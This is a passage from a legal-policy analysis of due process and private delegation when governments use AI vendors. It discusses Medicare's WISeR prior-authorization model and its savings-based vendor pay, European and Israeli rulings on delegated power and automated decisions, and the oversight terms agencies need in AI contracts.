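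The agency also has to find out whether its reviewers notice mistakes. It could put test files with known errors into the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch, as long as it removed the files before they affected anyone. Managers would learn far more from the results than from the override rate, and a claimant could use bad results as the kind of evidence that was missing in *Albathani*.

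Green would go further and require agencies to prove that human review works before they adopt an algorithm. Otherwise, Green argues, the reviewer mainly serves to take the blame for the vendor's and the agency's mistakes. The home-care figures support that worry, because it would be unfair to blame a caseworker for missing an error in a file she had four minutes to read.

The gap between what courts require and what would work is different for each weakness:

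| Weakness | How existing law treats it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The award takes effect before anyone looks | A constitutional defect in some federal courts | Keeping the old award in place until an official has reviewed any cut |
| Officials can change awards but not the policy | Unconstitutional if nobody in government can reject the policy; otherwise it may break the rules on public comment | A senior official who knows the system's settings and can have them changed |
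| Officials know too little to disagree | Usually a breach of a statute or regulation; a due process problem if the person cannot contest the award | Showing caseworkers the evidence, the previous award and the reasons for any change |
| Officials almost never disagree | Not a constitutional defect in itself, though it can support a claim under a statute | Enough time, regular tests, and no penalty for a reasonable override |

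The legal rules may even push an agency towards the less effective kind of review. Its lawyers would probably feel safest if a caseworker approved all 2,000 proposals, since every award would then have an official's name on it. In the example, that approach leaves 28 more errors a month than reviewing only the cuts. But if silence can count as approval, the agency could hold every proposal for two weeks, in which any caseworker could reject it, and spend nearly all of its 140 hours on the people who stood to lose care.

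## What if the vendor profits from the decisions?

A vendor that earns more when people get less creates a due process problem, even if officials can override its system. Courts have long forbidden judges to profit from their rulings, but they are more tolerant of people whose initial decisions someone neutral can reconsider. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, now pays AI vendors a share of what it saves when they refuse to approve treatment. A challenge to this arrangement would be stronger than one the Supreme Court rejected in 1982, but it would probably still fail.

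So far, the home-care vendor in this example has earned the same amount whatever its system proposed. Suppose instead that the agency paid it a quarter of any savings, and that an hour of care cost $30. A setting that gave people 17 hours of care a week instead of 24 would save 168,000 hours a week, and the vendor would earn $1.26 million a week from those savings.

### Judges who gain from convictions

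In the 1920s, village mayors in Ohio could try people for breaking the state's ban on alcohol. The mayor of North College Hill convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and kept $12 in court costs for himself. The mayor would have received nothing for an acquittal. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because a judge may not have a direct, substantial financial interest in convicting. It was enough that the system offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge", and Tumey did not have to prove that the money had swayed this mayor.

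In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the village's mayor fined Ward $100 for two traffic offences. The mayor took no share of the fines, but fines and court fees supplied more than a third of the village's income. The Court held that a mayor responsible for the village's finances faced the same kind of temptation as one who kept part of the fines. Ward could have had a new trial in another court, but the justices said he was entitled to "a neutral and detached judge in the first instance".

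### A looser rule for enforcers

In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), officials enforcing child labour law assessed $103,000 in penalties against a restaurant company. Their agency could keep the penalties it collected to cover its enforcement costs. An administrative law judge reduced the total to $18,500. The Supreme Court upheld the system because the officials acted more like prosecutors than judges, and a company that objected got a fresh hearing before someone with no stake in the money.

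The Court warned that a personal financial interest in enforcement could "in some contexts raise serious constitutional questions". But the penalties in this case came to less than 1% of the agency's budget, and no official's salary depended on them.

Courts are less tolerant of people who write rules for their competitors, as *Carter Coal* showed. The D.C. Circuit applied that principle to a public body in its 2016 Amtrak ruling. Amtrak and a federal railway agency were jointly writing standards that could expose freight railways to investigations and damages. Amtrak competes with those railways for space on the tracks, and Congress had told it to run itself as a profit-making business. The agency could not block Amtrak's proposals on its own, because an arbitrator would settle any disagreement. The court held that this arrangement violated due process.

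In 2018 the same court removed the arbitration clause and let the rest of the law stand, because without the clause the agency could reject proposed rules. Giving a disinterested official the power to reject rules can therefore cure the rule-writer's conflict of interest. Under *Ward*, however, a later appeal does not cure a judge's conflict of interest.

### Hearing officers chosen by insurers

The closest precedent for AI vendors also comes from Medicare. Private insurers handled claims under Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care. If an insurer refused a claim and upheld the refusal on review, a patient with more than $100 at stake could have a hearing. The insurer chose the hearing officer, whose decision was final. William McClure claimed the cost of an air ambulance, and the officer allowed only part of it because a suitable hospital was closer to his home.

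In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lower court's view that the hearing officers could not be impartial when the insurers selected and paid them. It presumed that the officers were fair unless a claimant showed a conflict of interest or some other specific reason to disqualify them. The insurers had no such conflict, because the federal government paid the claims and reimbursed the officers' salaries. Without proof that the insurers had a financial interest, the Court saw "no basis for assuming a derivative bias among their hearing officers".

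*McClure* allows private companies to help decide who receives public money, but its reasoning depends on the companies having nothing to gain from denying payment.

### How Medicare's WISeR model works

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031. About 6.4 million people are in the part of Medicare it affects, according to Think Global Health. The model covers more than a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assigned one technology company to each state.

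A doctor can ask the company to approve a treatment in advance, which is called prior authorization. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Either way, the company applies Medicare's existing coverage rules.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows AI to approve requests by itself but requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The vendor supplies that clinician, and no government official has to look at a request before the vendor refuses it.

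The ordinary Medicare contractors, also private companies, still formally pay or deny each claim. But they "are bound by the determinations of the model participants", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision about the programme. An anonymous engineer at one vendor told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions. If true, that would matter a great deal to a delegation claim, but it conflicts with the official documents.

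The vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient's life or health. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's specialists, but nobody can appeal the refusal itself. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor who wants to appeal must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and have it denied. Medicare's usual appeals then apply, which can lead to an administrative law judge and eventually a federal court. The doctor must warn the patient before treatment that Medicare may not pay, and a patient who agrees to go ahead may have to pay the bill.

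### How the vendors make money

CMS pays a vendor 25% of the spending it is credited with preventing. Press reports and one lawsuit gave a figure of up to 20%, but the participant guide sets the higher rate. For each refusal of a prior authorization request, the payment is:

*B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

Here *B* is what Medicare usually pays for the treatment and related services in that region. The discount *d* is the share of claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The multiplier *q* is 100% if the vendor's quality score is at least 85, 95% if it is 60 to 84, and 90% if it is lower.

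Suppose a procedure normally costs Medicare $8,000 and the discount is 3%:

| Outcome | Payment to the vendor |
|---|---|
| The vendor approves the request | $0 |
| It refuses, with a top quality score | $1,940 |
| It refuses, with the lowest quality score | $1,746 |
| It refuses, but a resubmission or appeal succeeds | $0 |

The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent. A vendor with a top score and 1,000 lasting refusals at this price would earn $1.94 million. Adding 112 wrongful refusals that nobody reversed would earn it slightly more, even if its score fell to the lowest band.

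CMS says it has other ways to discourage wrongful refusals. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS audits decisions, and vendors bear the cost of processing every resubmission. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS can also withhold a vendor's pay or remove the vendor from the programme, and it pays a vendor only once per patient for a given service. Losing the contract would cost a vendor far more than losing 10% of each payment. But the rule that a vendor earns nothing from a reversed refusal works only if someone contests the refusal, so the vendor keeps the money if a patient in pain gives up.

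Vendors also have a reason to keep doctors in the programme. A doctor with at least 10 requests and a 90% approval rate can become exempt from review, and the vendor then earns nothing from that doctor's requests. The vendor's own decisions determine the approval rate.

Software that cannot refuse a request can still affect the number of refusals, because it approves some requests immediately and sends the rest to a clinician. An update that sent more requests for review would give the vendor more opportunities to earn money. Reviewers often defer to automated advice, so requiring a person to make every refusal offers limited protection.

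There is a good case for reviewing these treatments. Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they have a financial reason to do too much, and unnecessary surgery can injure patients. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites an evaluation of prior authorization for routine ambulance trips that found no harm to patients' access to care. These findings support reviewing claims, but they don't support paying reviewers for refusals. CMS pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, and it could have tested AI on the same terms.

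### What happened in the first months

In Texas, the vendor approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. If both figures cover the same requests, physicians approved 58% of those not approved at first (22 of every 38). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took the figures as a sign that AI was refusing too much care. The figures are also consistent with a system that approves simple requests and leaves harder ones to people, as the rules intend.

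Private Medicare plans approve more than 92% of such requests. That comparison is weak, since CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them. Results also vary by vendor. The head of Humata Health, which runs the programme in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that the company approved 88% of requests immediately and many of the others after review.

EFF sued for records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. Two vendors had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, the vendor for Washington state, had refused more than it approved, according to EFF. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described waiting patients crying in pain.

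Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, had told CMS about a month before launch that its software was not ready. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software worked. This probably helped patients, but it also meant a company's development schedule could determine whether anyone in Ohio reviewed a request.

A second set of records, released in October, contains CMS's letters to four vendors. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter in February, and that CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" in March. CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. The New Jersey vendor accepted full responsibility for its backlog, while Arizona's vendor said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical decisions.

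The letters are evidence that CMS was supervising the vendors, which would help the government in court. They don't show that anyone lost necessary care. The clearest evidence of delay is a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, which Hanson also reports. Approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks.

In its public defence, CMS says that clinicians make every refusal and that its audits and penalties discourage bad ones. Federal officials also say that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). In the records case, CMS denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the suit.

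### Attempts to end the programme

In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. CMS's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, argued that the announcement was only guidance, that participation was voluntary and that coverage rules had not changed. GAO rejected these arguments on 12 May 2026. Doctors in the six states could not avoid the vendors, even though the vendors themselves had volunteered. GAO found that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to companies whose pay depends on reducing Medicare's spending, and that this could change the outcome of claims.

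The finding let Democrats propose a repeal that senators could not filibuster. The Senate defeated it 46 to 50, along party lines, on 16 July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In June, the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that banned funding for WISeR, but the bill stalled.

The programme was still running in November under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026. Congress could stop it in the next spending bill, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. CMS has postponed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation. But in its planning documents, CMS considers adding cancer treatment and air ambulances, the service at issue in McClure's claim.

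### Would a constitutional claim succeed?

Nobody appears to have challenged WISeR on constitutional grounds. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) seeks only records, and *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the suit does not try to stop the programme.

A patient who did bring a due process claim could use *McClure* against the government. The Court trusted the hearing officers because the insurers gained nothing by refusing claims, whereas a WISeR vendor earns money only from refusals. The vendor is much like the mayor who collected $12 for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal. Its clinicians may receive fixed salaries, but the Court found a due process violation in *Ward* even though the mayor did not keep the fines.

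The government would answer that a vendor, unlike a judge, makes a first decision about a claim, which an administrative law judge with no financial stake can later consider afresh. McClure had no such appeal, so the hearing officer's impartiality mattered more in his case. Medicare has also long paid some auditors a share of the overpayments they find, although those auditors review only claims that Medicare has already paid. The Fifth Circuit's rejection of a due process claim in the horseracing case also suggests that courts do not readily find this kind of bias.

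*Jerrico* helps the government less than it first appears to. The penalties in that case were a tiny part of the agency's budget, while refusals provide all of a vendor's income from WISeR. The restaurant company could also get a hearing before it had to pay. A WISeR patient must have the treatment and risk the bill before getting a hearing, and someone who needs an expensive implant might not be able to do that.

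Courts might refuse to hear even a strong argument about bias. In *Heckler v. Ringer* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a man who could not afford an operation without Medicare's promise to pay still had to have the operation and submit a claim before he could sue. The law that lets CMS run such experiments also bars courts from reviewing their design, though judges usually require very clear wording before they apply a bar like this to constitutional claims.

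The patient would also have to show a protected interest in payment. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), injured workers had no such interest until someone had found their treatment reasonable and necessary. Patients could reply that Medicare entitles them to covered care, and that the biased decision is whether their care is covered.

A court would probably uphold the programme as a whole because of the independent appeal. A patient who had paid for treatment after a refusal would be a better claimant than an advocacy group, especially with evidence that the vendor had refused similar requests without good reason. CMS could remove most of the due process problem by paying vendors the same amount for an approval as for a refusal.

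That change would not answer a private delegation claim. The clinician who can overrule the AI works for the vendor, so no official can override a refusal before it takes effect. The government would stress that CMS sets the coverage rules, audits the vendors and can dismiss them, and that a refusal does not legally prevent treatment. The result might depend on where the patient lived. Texas is in the Fifth Circuit, which requires public control before a private body's enforcement decisions take effect, while Ohio is in the Sixth, which has accepted review afterwards.

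## How do constitutions outside the United States treat the question?

US federal courts usually accept a private company's work if an official could have rejected it before it took effect. Courts in Europe and Israel have sometimes required more, looking at how much judgment the company exercised and how officials used its work in practice. Israel's supreme court has ruled that a company may not run a prison, however closely officials supervise it. Most of these rules are narrower than they first appear, and several would not help a person whose care hours an AI system had cut.

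### The European Union's limit on discretion

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, wanted to hold down the price of scrap iron. Imported scrap cost more than scrap from member countries, so steel companies that used scrap had to pay into a fund that evened out the difference. The Community's executive, the High Authority, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run this system and work out how much each company owed.

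Two sister companies named Meroni did not pay, and in October 1956 the High Authority ordered them to. Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, found in the court's files that Meroni had accused big steel companies of dominating the private bodies at the expense of small companies, a complaint similar to the one about competitors in *Carter Coal*. The High Authority at first denied responsibility for what the private bodies had decided, although it had issued the payment orders itself.

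The Community's court annulled the orders in 1958, and *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project* (Patrin, 2021) explains why. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and publish data, but it had not imposed those duties on the private bodies, and it could not give them freer powers than its own. The court added that such bodies may exercise only "clearly defined executive powers", which judges can check against objective criteria. They may not have wide discretion over policy, because that "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate". The public institution must also supervise them fully (Simoncini, 2025).

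Under this rule, known as the *Meroni* doctrine, a vendor could apply a formula that the public body had written. It would probably violate the doctrine if it chose for itself how to weigh the harm of giving someone an hour too little care against that of giving an hour too much. The US coal boards of 1940, by contrast, could propose prices because a commission had the final say. An EU institution could also take a company's advice and then make its own decision. But the scrap scheme failed despite the High Authority's formal orders, so having an official sign each award might not be enough.

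The Court of Justice of the European Union relaxed the doctrine in 2014. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, can restrict short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA the kind of discretion *Meroni* forbids. In *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the court upheld the power because conditions and criteria limit ESMA's discretion. For example, ESMA may act only if there is a threat to the markets or the financial system that national regulators have not dealt with, and a ban lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it. Deciding whether a market is under threat still takes considerable judgment, so the doctrine no longer limits delegation to mechanical decisions.

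An AI vendor might not benefit from the looser version of the doctrine. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) notes that the court pointed out that the EU legislature had created ESMA, whereas the scrap bodies were set up under private law. A cautious lawyer would assume that the stricter version still applies to companies. The doctrine also governs only the EU's own institutions, so it would apply if the European Commission bought a system to award research grants, but not if a German city bought one to award home care.

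### Police powers in France and public servants in Germany

French law requires airlines to fly foreigners back when border officials refuse them entry and request their return. Airlines that don't comply can be fined up to €30,000. Air France argued that the requirement would force it to do police work by holding unwilling and sometimes dangerous passengers.

France's constitutional court agreed about the principle but upheld the law, which required airlines to transport people being sent back. In *Decision no. 2021-940 QPC of 15 October 2021* (2021), the Conseil constitutionnel relied on Article 12 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, under which the "public force" exists for everyone's benefit and not for the use of those who control it. The court inferred that the state may not delegate to private persons the general police powers that go with using force. It treated this ban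 as part of France's constitutional identity, which allowed it to apply the ban even to a statute that only carried out an EU directive. The law was upheld because officials alone decided whom to send back, only the police could restrain anyone, and the airline had no role beyond providing transport.

The ban's scope is unclear. French lawyers distinguish general police powers, which protect public order as a whole, from special ones, which cover a particular field. *Ce général qui n'en est pas un* (2022), a French commentary, criticizes the judges for leaving out special powers without giving a reason and then applying the rule to one of them. The criticism is fair, and these flaws make the ruling hard to use as a guide. The ban would probably cover a company whose system ordered a person's detention, but it would not cover one whose system proposed care hours, because awarding care does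 not require force.

Article 33(4) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, reserves the permanent exercise of sovereign authority, as a rule, for public servants who owe the state a special duty of loyalty. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted one for secure psychiatric hospitals in Hesse, where nurses employed by a company had locked a patient in his room. The court relied partly on the fact that a public body still owned the company. A privately owned AI vendor could not count on the same treatment, although German lawyers disagree about how far the clause covers benefits as opposed to coercion.

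### Why Israel's supreme court rejected a supervised private prison

In 2004 Israel's parliament passed a law to set up one privately run prison. The law required the government to supervise the company and its employees and restricted what they could do to prisoners, according to Quimbee's *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance*. A law college's human rights department sued. Before the prison had taken any prisoners, the Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one, as JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court bans for-profit prisons* (2009) reported.

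In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), one of the challengers' two arguments was that a private company's guards would be more likely to abuse prisoners. The court's president, Dorit Beinisch, was reluctant to rely on this argument because it was an uncertain prediction, which she considered a doubtful reason for overturning a statute.

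Beinisch and most of her colleagues accepted the other argument, that handing over the prison violated the prisoners' rights in itself. The state may take away a person's liberty only to serve an essential public interest, so it matters whose interests the jailer serves. A company that runs a prison for profit uses force on prisoners partly for its owners' benefit, and Beinisch thought this harmed the prisoners' liberty and dignity however well the guards behaved.

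More supervision could not remedy this injury, because even if inspectors can prevent beatings, the prisoner would still be under the power of a business that profits from holding him. The government could offer little justification beyond budget savings, which the court did not think enough.

Medina, in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, objects that the court relied on assumptions about the effects of privatisation and offered no evidence. The objection is strong against the claim that a profit-making culture breeds abuse, but weaker against Beinisch's main argument, which does not depend on how prisoners fare. However, that argument includes no reply to someone who thinks a well-treated prisoner has no reason to care who employs the guard. State prisons also buy food, locks and cameras from for-profit companies, so there has to be a line between supplying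 a prison and controlling the people inside it.

Software could fall on either side of that line. If a company's system recommended isolating a prisoner and a prison officer decided, the company would look like a supplier. If the system locked the cell by itself, Beinisch's reasoning would probably apply even if an officer could unlock it a minute later. A vendor that took a quarter of the savings from cutting home care would also profit from a public power over vulnerable people. But it would not hold anyone by force, and the Israeli court did not say that the state must run every public service itself.

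### Algorithms that revise their own rules

Two European courts have ruled on systems that change while a government is using them. In France, senators challenged a 2018 data protection law that let agencies make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that a learning algorithm could end up writing regulations, a power the French constitution gives mainly to the prime minister, and that officials would no longer know which rules they were applying.

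In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the judges upheld the law because it came with safeguards. An agency may let an algorithm decide by itself only on these conditions:

- The body responsible for the processing, normally the agency, has set the rules and criteria in advance.
- The agency tells the person that it used an algorithm and, if asked, explains the algorithm's main features.
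- The person can appeal to officials, who may not rely on the algorithm alone when they reconsider the case.
- The algorithm does not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

In France, the condition about sensitive data would stop a system like the home-care one from issuing awards by itself, because care files contain health data. The duty to explain also limits vendors' secrecy, because an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if a protected secret prevents it from explaining how the algorithm works.

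On learning systems, the judges held that the responsible body must have a proper grasp of the algorithm and of how it changes ("ses évolutions"), so that it can explain to people in detail how their cases were handled. They concluded that no agency may rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the responsible body's control and approval.

Under an EU directive on passenger records, governments screen airline booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), often called *Ligue des droits humains*, that respect for fundamental rights confines these powers to what is strictly necessary. The directive lets authorities compare passengers with "pre-determined" criteria. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the court read that word as ruling out machine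 learning that can change the assessment "without human intervention or review". The judges were also concerned that passengers could not contest a match if nobody could say why the system had picked them out. Officials must check every match themselves before acting on it.

### Do these rulings cover a vendor's update?

Read literally, neither ruling covers most commercial AI, because the vendor's engineers make the changes. A vendor could say that its updates always involve human intervention.

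The French reasoning extends beyond algorithms that revise themselves. The judges allowed automated decisions because the responsible body had set the criteria beforehand and could explain them. An agency that installed a vendor's update without testing it could do neither. The requirement to understand changes to the algorithm does not depend on who made them, so a French court would probably apply it to a vendor's update, provided it treated the agency and not the vendor as the responsible body. Otherwise the vendor could approve its own changes.

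The EU ruling is harder to extend, because the court was interpreting one word in a directive about passengers. That directive makes a public unit in each country responsible for setting and reviewing the criteria, so a vendor that changed them on its own would be doing the unit's job. The same reasoning would apply to other public services only if their own legislation contained a similar rule.

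Germany's constitutional court has come closest to addressing vendors directly. In 2023 it found that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse personal data automatically. Hesse's police were using software from the American company Palantir. The judges warned that software from private companies or foreign states brings a risk of unnoticed manipulation, and they wanted special safeguards before the police used systems that learn. The court did not rule against the laws for this reason, but the warning shows that the judges regarded outside control of the software as a constitutional concern.

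The French conditions have a large gap because they apply only when an algorithm is the sole basis for a decision. No French statute defines an automated administrative decision (Lanna 2026, *France*). An agency could therefore argue that the conditions do not apply once a caseworker clicks "approve".

### When a private score counts as the decision

The EU's highest court has partly closed that gap in a case about loans. SCHUFA, a private German company, predicts how likely people are to repay a debt. It gave a lender negative information about a woman, called OQ in the case, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

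The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned credit scores from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

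Such decisions are forbidden unless the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. People must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

*SCHUFA* was about private companies, but the GDPR also covers public bodies. In the earlier example, hurried reviewers changed only 3.9% of the home-care system's figures, so a European court might well conclude that the agency drew strongly on the system. The agency would then need a statute that authorised automated awards and safeguarded health data. The low rate of changes would matter little under *Consumers' Research*.

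The comparison with *SCHUFA* is inexact because SCHUFA sold scores to many lenders on its own account, whereas a vendor usually handles files on an agency's behalf, and the agency remains responsible for explaining the result. The judges also did not say how strongly a decision-maker must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, or what should happen if officials nearly always agree with a system because it is nearly always right. The ruling could therefore cover an agency with excellent software but not one whose caseworkers often overrule poor software.

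The same court dealt with secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, after a phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This ruling is more useful than the Houston one to someone who wants to know why their score fell.

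### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is meant to make human review effective before anything goes wrong. The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's rights ombudsman, notes that the Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, employment, essential public services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A system that helps a public authority grant or reduce benefits counts as high-risk.

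Under Article 14, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it properly. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Relying on a caseworker who has 4.2 minutes per file and does not understand how the system works would be hard to reconcile with these rules, although the Act sets no minimum time.

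The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act also covers updates but leaves much to the vendor. The vendor must reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that alters the system's purpose or affects whether it meets the rules. For most public services, the vendor carries out this assessment itself. It would therefore decide whether its own update was substantial and whether it was acceptable, and the Act does not require the agency's consent.

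### Which limits are stricter than the American ones?

The table compares the rules by whom they bind and whether an official's unused power to refuse would satisfy them.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Is an unused power to refuse enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US private nondelegation doctrine | Federal bodies | Usually, if officials can use it before the output takes effect |
| EU *Meroni* doctrine | EU institutions | Probably not, if a private body makes the policy choices |
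| French ban on delegating police powers | The French state | Probably not, if a company controls the use of force |
| Israeli private prison ruling | The Israeli state | No |
| French rules on algorithms | French agencies that decide by algorithm alone | It may take the decision outside the rules |
| *SCHUFA* | Public and private bodies in the EU | No, if they rely strongly on the output |

*SCHUFA* marks the most important difference from American law for everyday decisions about benefits. American judges protect a chain of authority, which stays intact as long as an official at the end of it can say no. The European right belongs to the person affected by the decision, who gains nothing if the official never uses that power. The Israeli ruling is stricter still, because the judges saw the company's control over prisoners as the injury itself, but it covers far fewer cases.

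*Meroni* is stricter about policy because the EU's institutions have only the powers that the member states gave them by treaty, so judges are wary of letting an institution pass its choices to a body the treaties don't mention. The French rules go further than American constitutional law on updates because they require an agency to be able to explain its decisions, which it cannot do if it no longer understands how its software works.

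The American doctrine is broader in that it covers any federal power, including the power to award benefits, while the French police ruling and the Israeli prison ruling are about force. It is also harder for a legislature to avoid. A European parliament can authorise automated decisions by passing a law with suitable safeguards, and EU lawmakers could amend the GDPR itself, but Congress cannot pass a statute that lets a company exercise federal power without supervision.

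## What must a government keep in its own hands when it buys AI?

A federal agency that buys an AI system must keep the power to reject the system's results before they bind anyone, even on policy grounds alone. Any American government that uses AI to cut protected benefits must also be able to explain each cut well enough for the recipient to contest it. The Constitution doesn't require most of the other contract terms that would help, such as advance notice of updates. But without them, officials may be unable to use the powers they have, because they can't reject a change they don't know about.

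### What the Constitution requires

Officials need authority over the system's objectives and thresholds, such as its penalties for proposing too few or too many hours of care. A federal agency must be able to overrule the vendor's choices on these matters, but it probably doesn't have to make the choices itself, since the Supreme Court let coal boards propose prices in 1940. Writing the choices into the contract would still be wise, so that voters know whom to blame.

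Records and explanations matter mainly for due process, as the Idaho and Houston rulings showed. For each award, the agency should keep the file it submitted, the version of the system that processed it, the instructions that version followed, the proposed figure and the final one. The agency usually doesn't need the model's weights.

Testing before use is partly a constitutional matter. Idaho lost its due process case because its formula was too unreliable, and an agency with no test results would struggle to defend its own system, even though skipping a test doesn't in itself violate due process.

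### What makes those powers usable

Version pinning gives officials time to examine a new version before it affects anyone, but it can't last indefinitely. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November (Zava, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026). Customers had 61 days to test a replacement and move to it. An agency that needs more time has to negotiate for it or run an openly licensed model on its own machines.

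The vendor should notify the government before changing the model, its default instructions or its filters, and the notice should describe what the vendor tested.

An agency's right to suspend the system helps show that the vendor is subordinate, since the Fifth Circuit gave weight to whether an agency can take the work back. But suspension only prevents future mistakes. To reverse past ones, the agency has to find everyone whose award came from the faulty version, which it can't do unless it recorded which version produced each award.

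To change vendors, an agency needs a copy of the data, a written policy, and a set of test cases that the new system must pass. It needs the policy and test cases because a new vendor's model will propose different hours for some people even if it receives identical files.

| Power | Constitutional concern it addresses | Does the Constitution require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing objectives and thresholds | A private company makes public policy | A federal agency must at least be able to overrule the vendor |
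| Testing before use | Unreliable decisions | Not as such, but an unreliable system can violate due process |
| Version pinning | Policy changes that no official approved | No |
| Notice of changes | Policy changes that no official approved | No |
| Records and explanations | People cannot contest decisions | Yes, if due process protects the benefit |
| Suspension | The vendor is not subordinate | Probably not, if officials can reject each result |
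| Reversing past decisions | People stay worse off after an unlawful decision | Often, but it may not replace approval before effect |
| A way to leave the vendor | The agency cannot afford to refuse | No |

### What the White House budget office tells agencies

In three memos, OMB tells federal agencies how to use and buy AI. The memos don't bind vendors or states, and a person who lost benefits could rarely sue to enforce them.

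M-25-21, issued in April 2025, comes closest to the constitutional requirements. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer people a timely human review and appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. But an agency could avoid all these duties by arguing that its caseworkers' judgment, not the AI, is the principal basis for each award.

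OMB issued M-25-22, on buying AI, the same day. It mainly covers privacy, the use of government data and a preference for American products, and it also tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor.

OMB's December 2025 memo on political bias, M-26-04, tells agencies to require political neutrality in their contracts and to obtain basic documentation from vendors. It only suggests that agencies consider asking for new disclosures when a model is updated. Federal policy is therefore stricter about a model's political slant than about an update that moves care from one group of disabled people to another.

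### The GSA contract clause

Unlike a memo, a contract clause binds the vendor. GSA published a draft clause, 552.239-7001, in March 2026, revised it in June, and released the final wording in late September.

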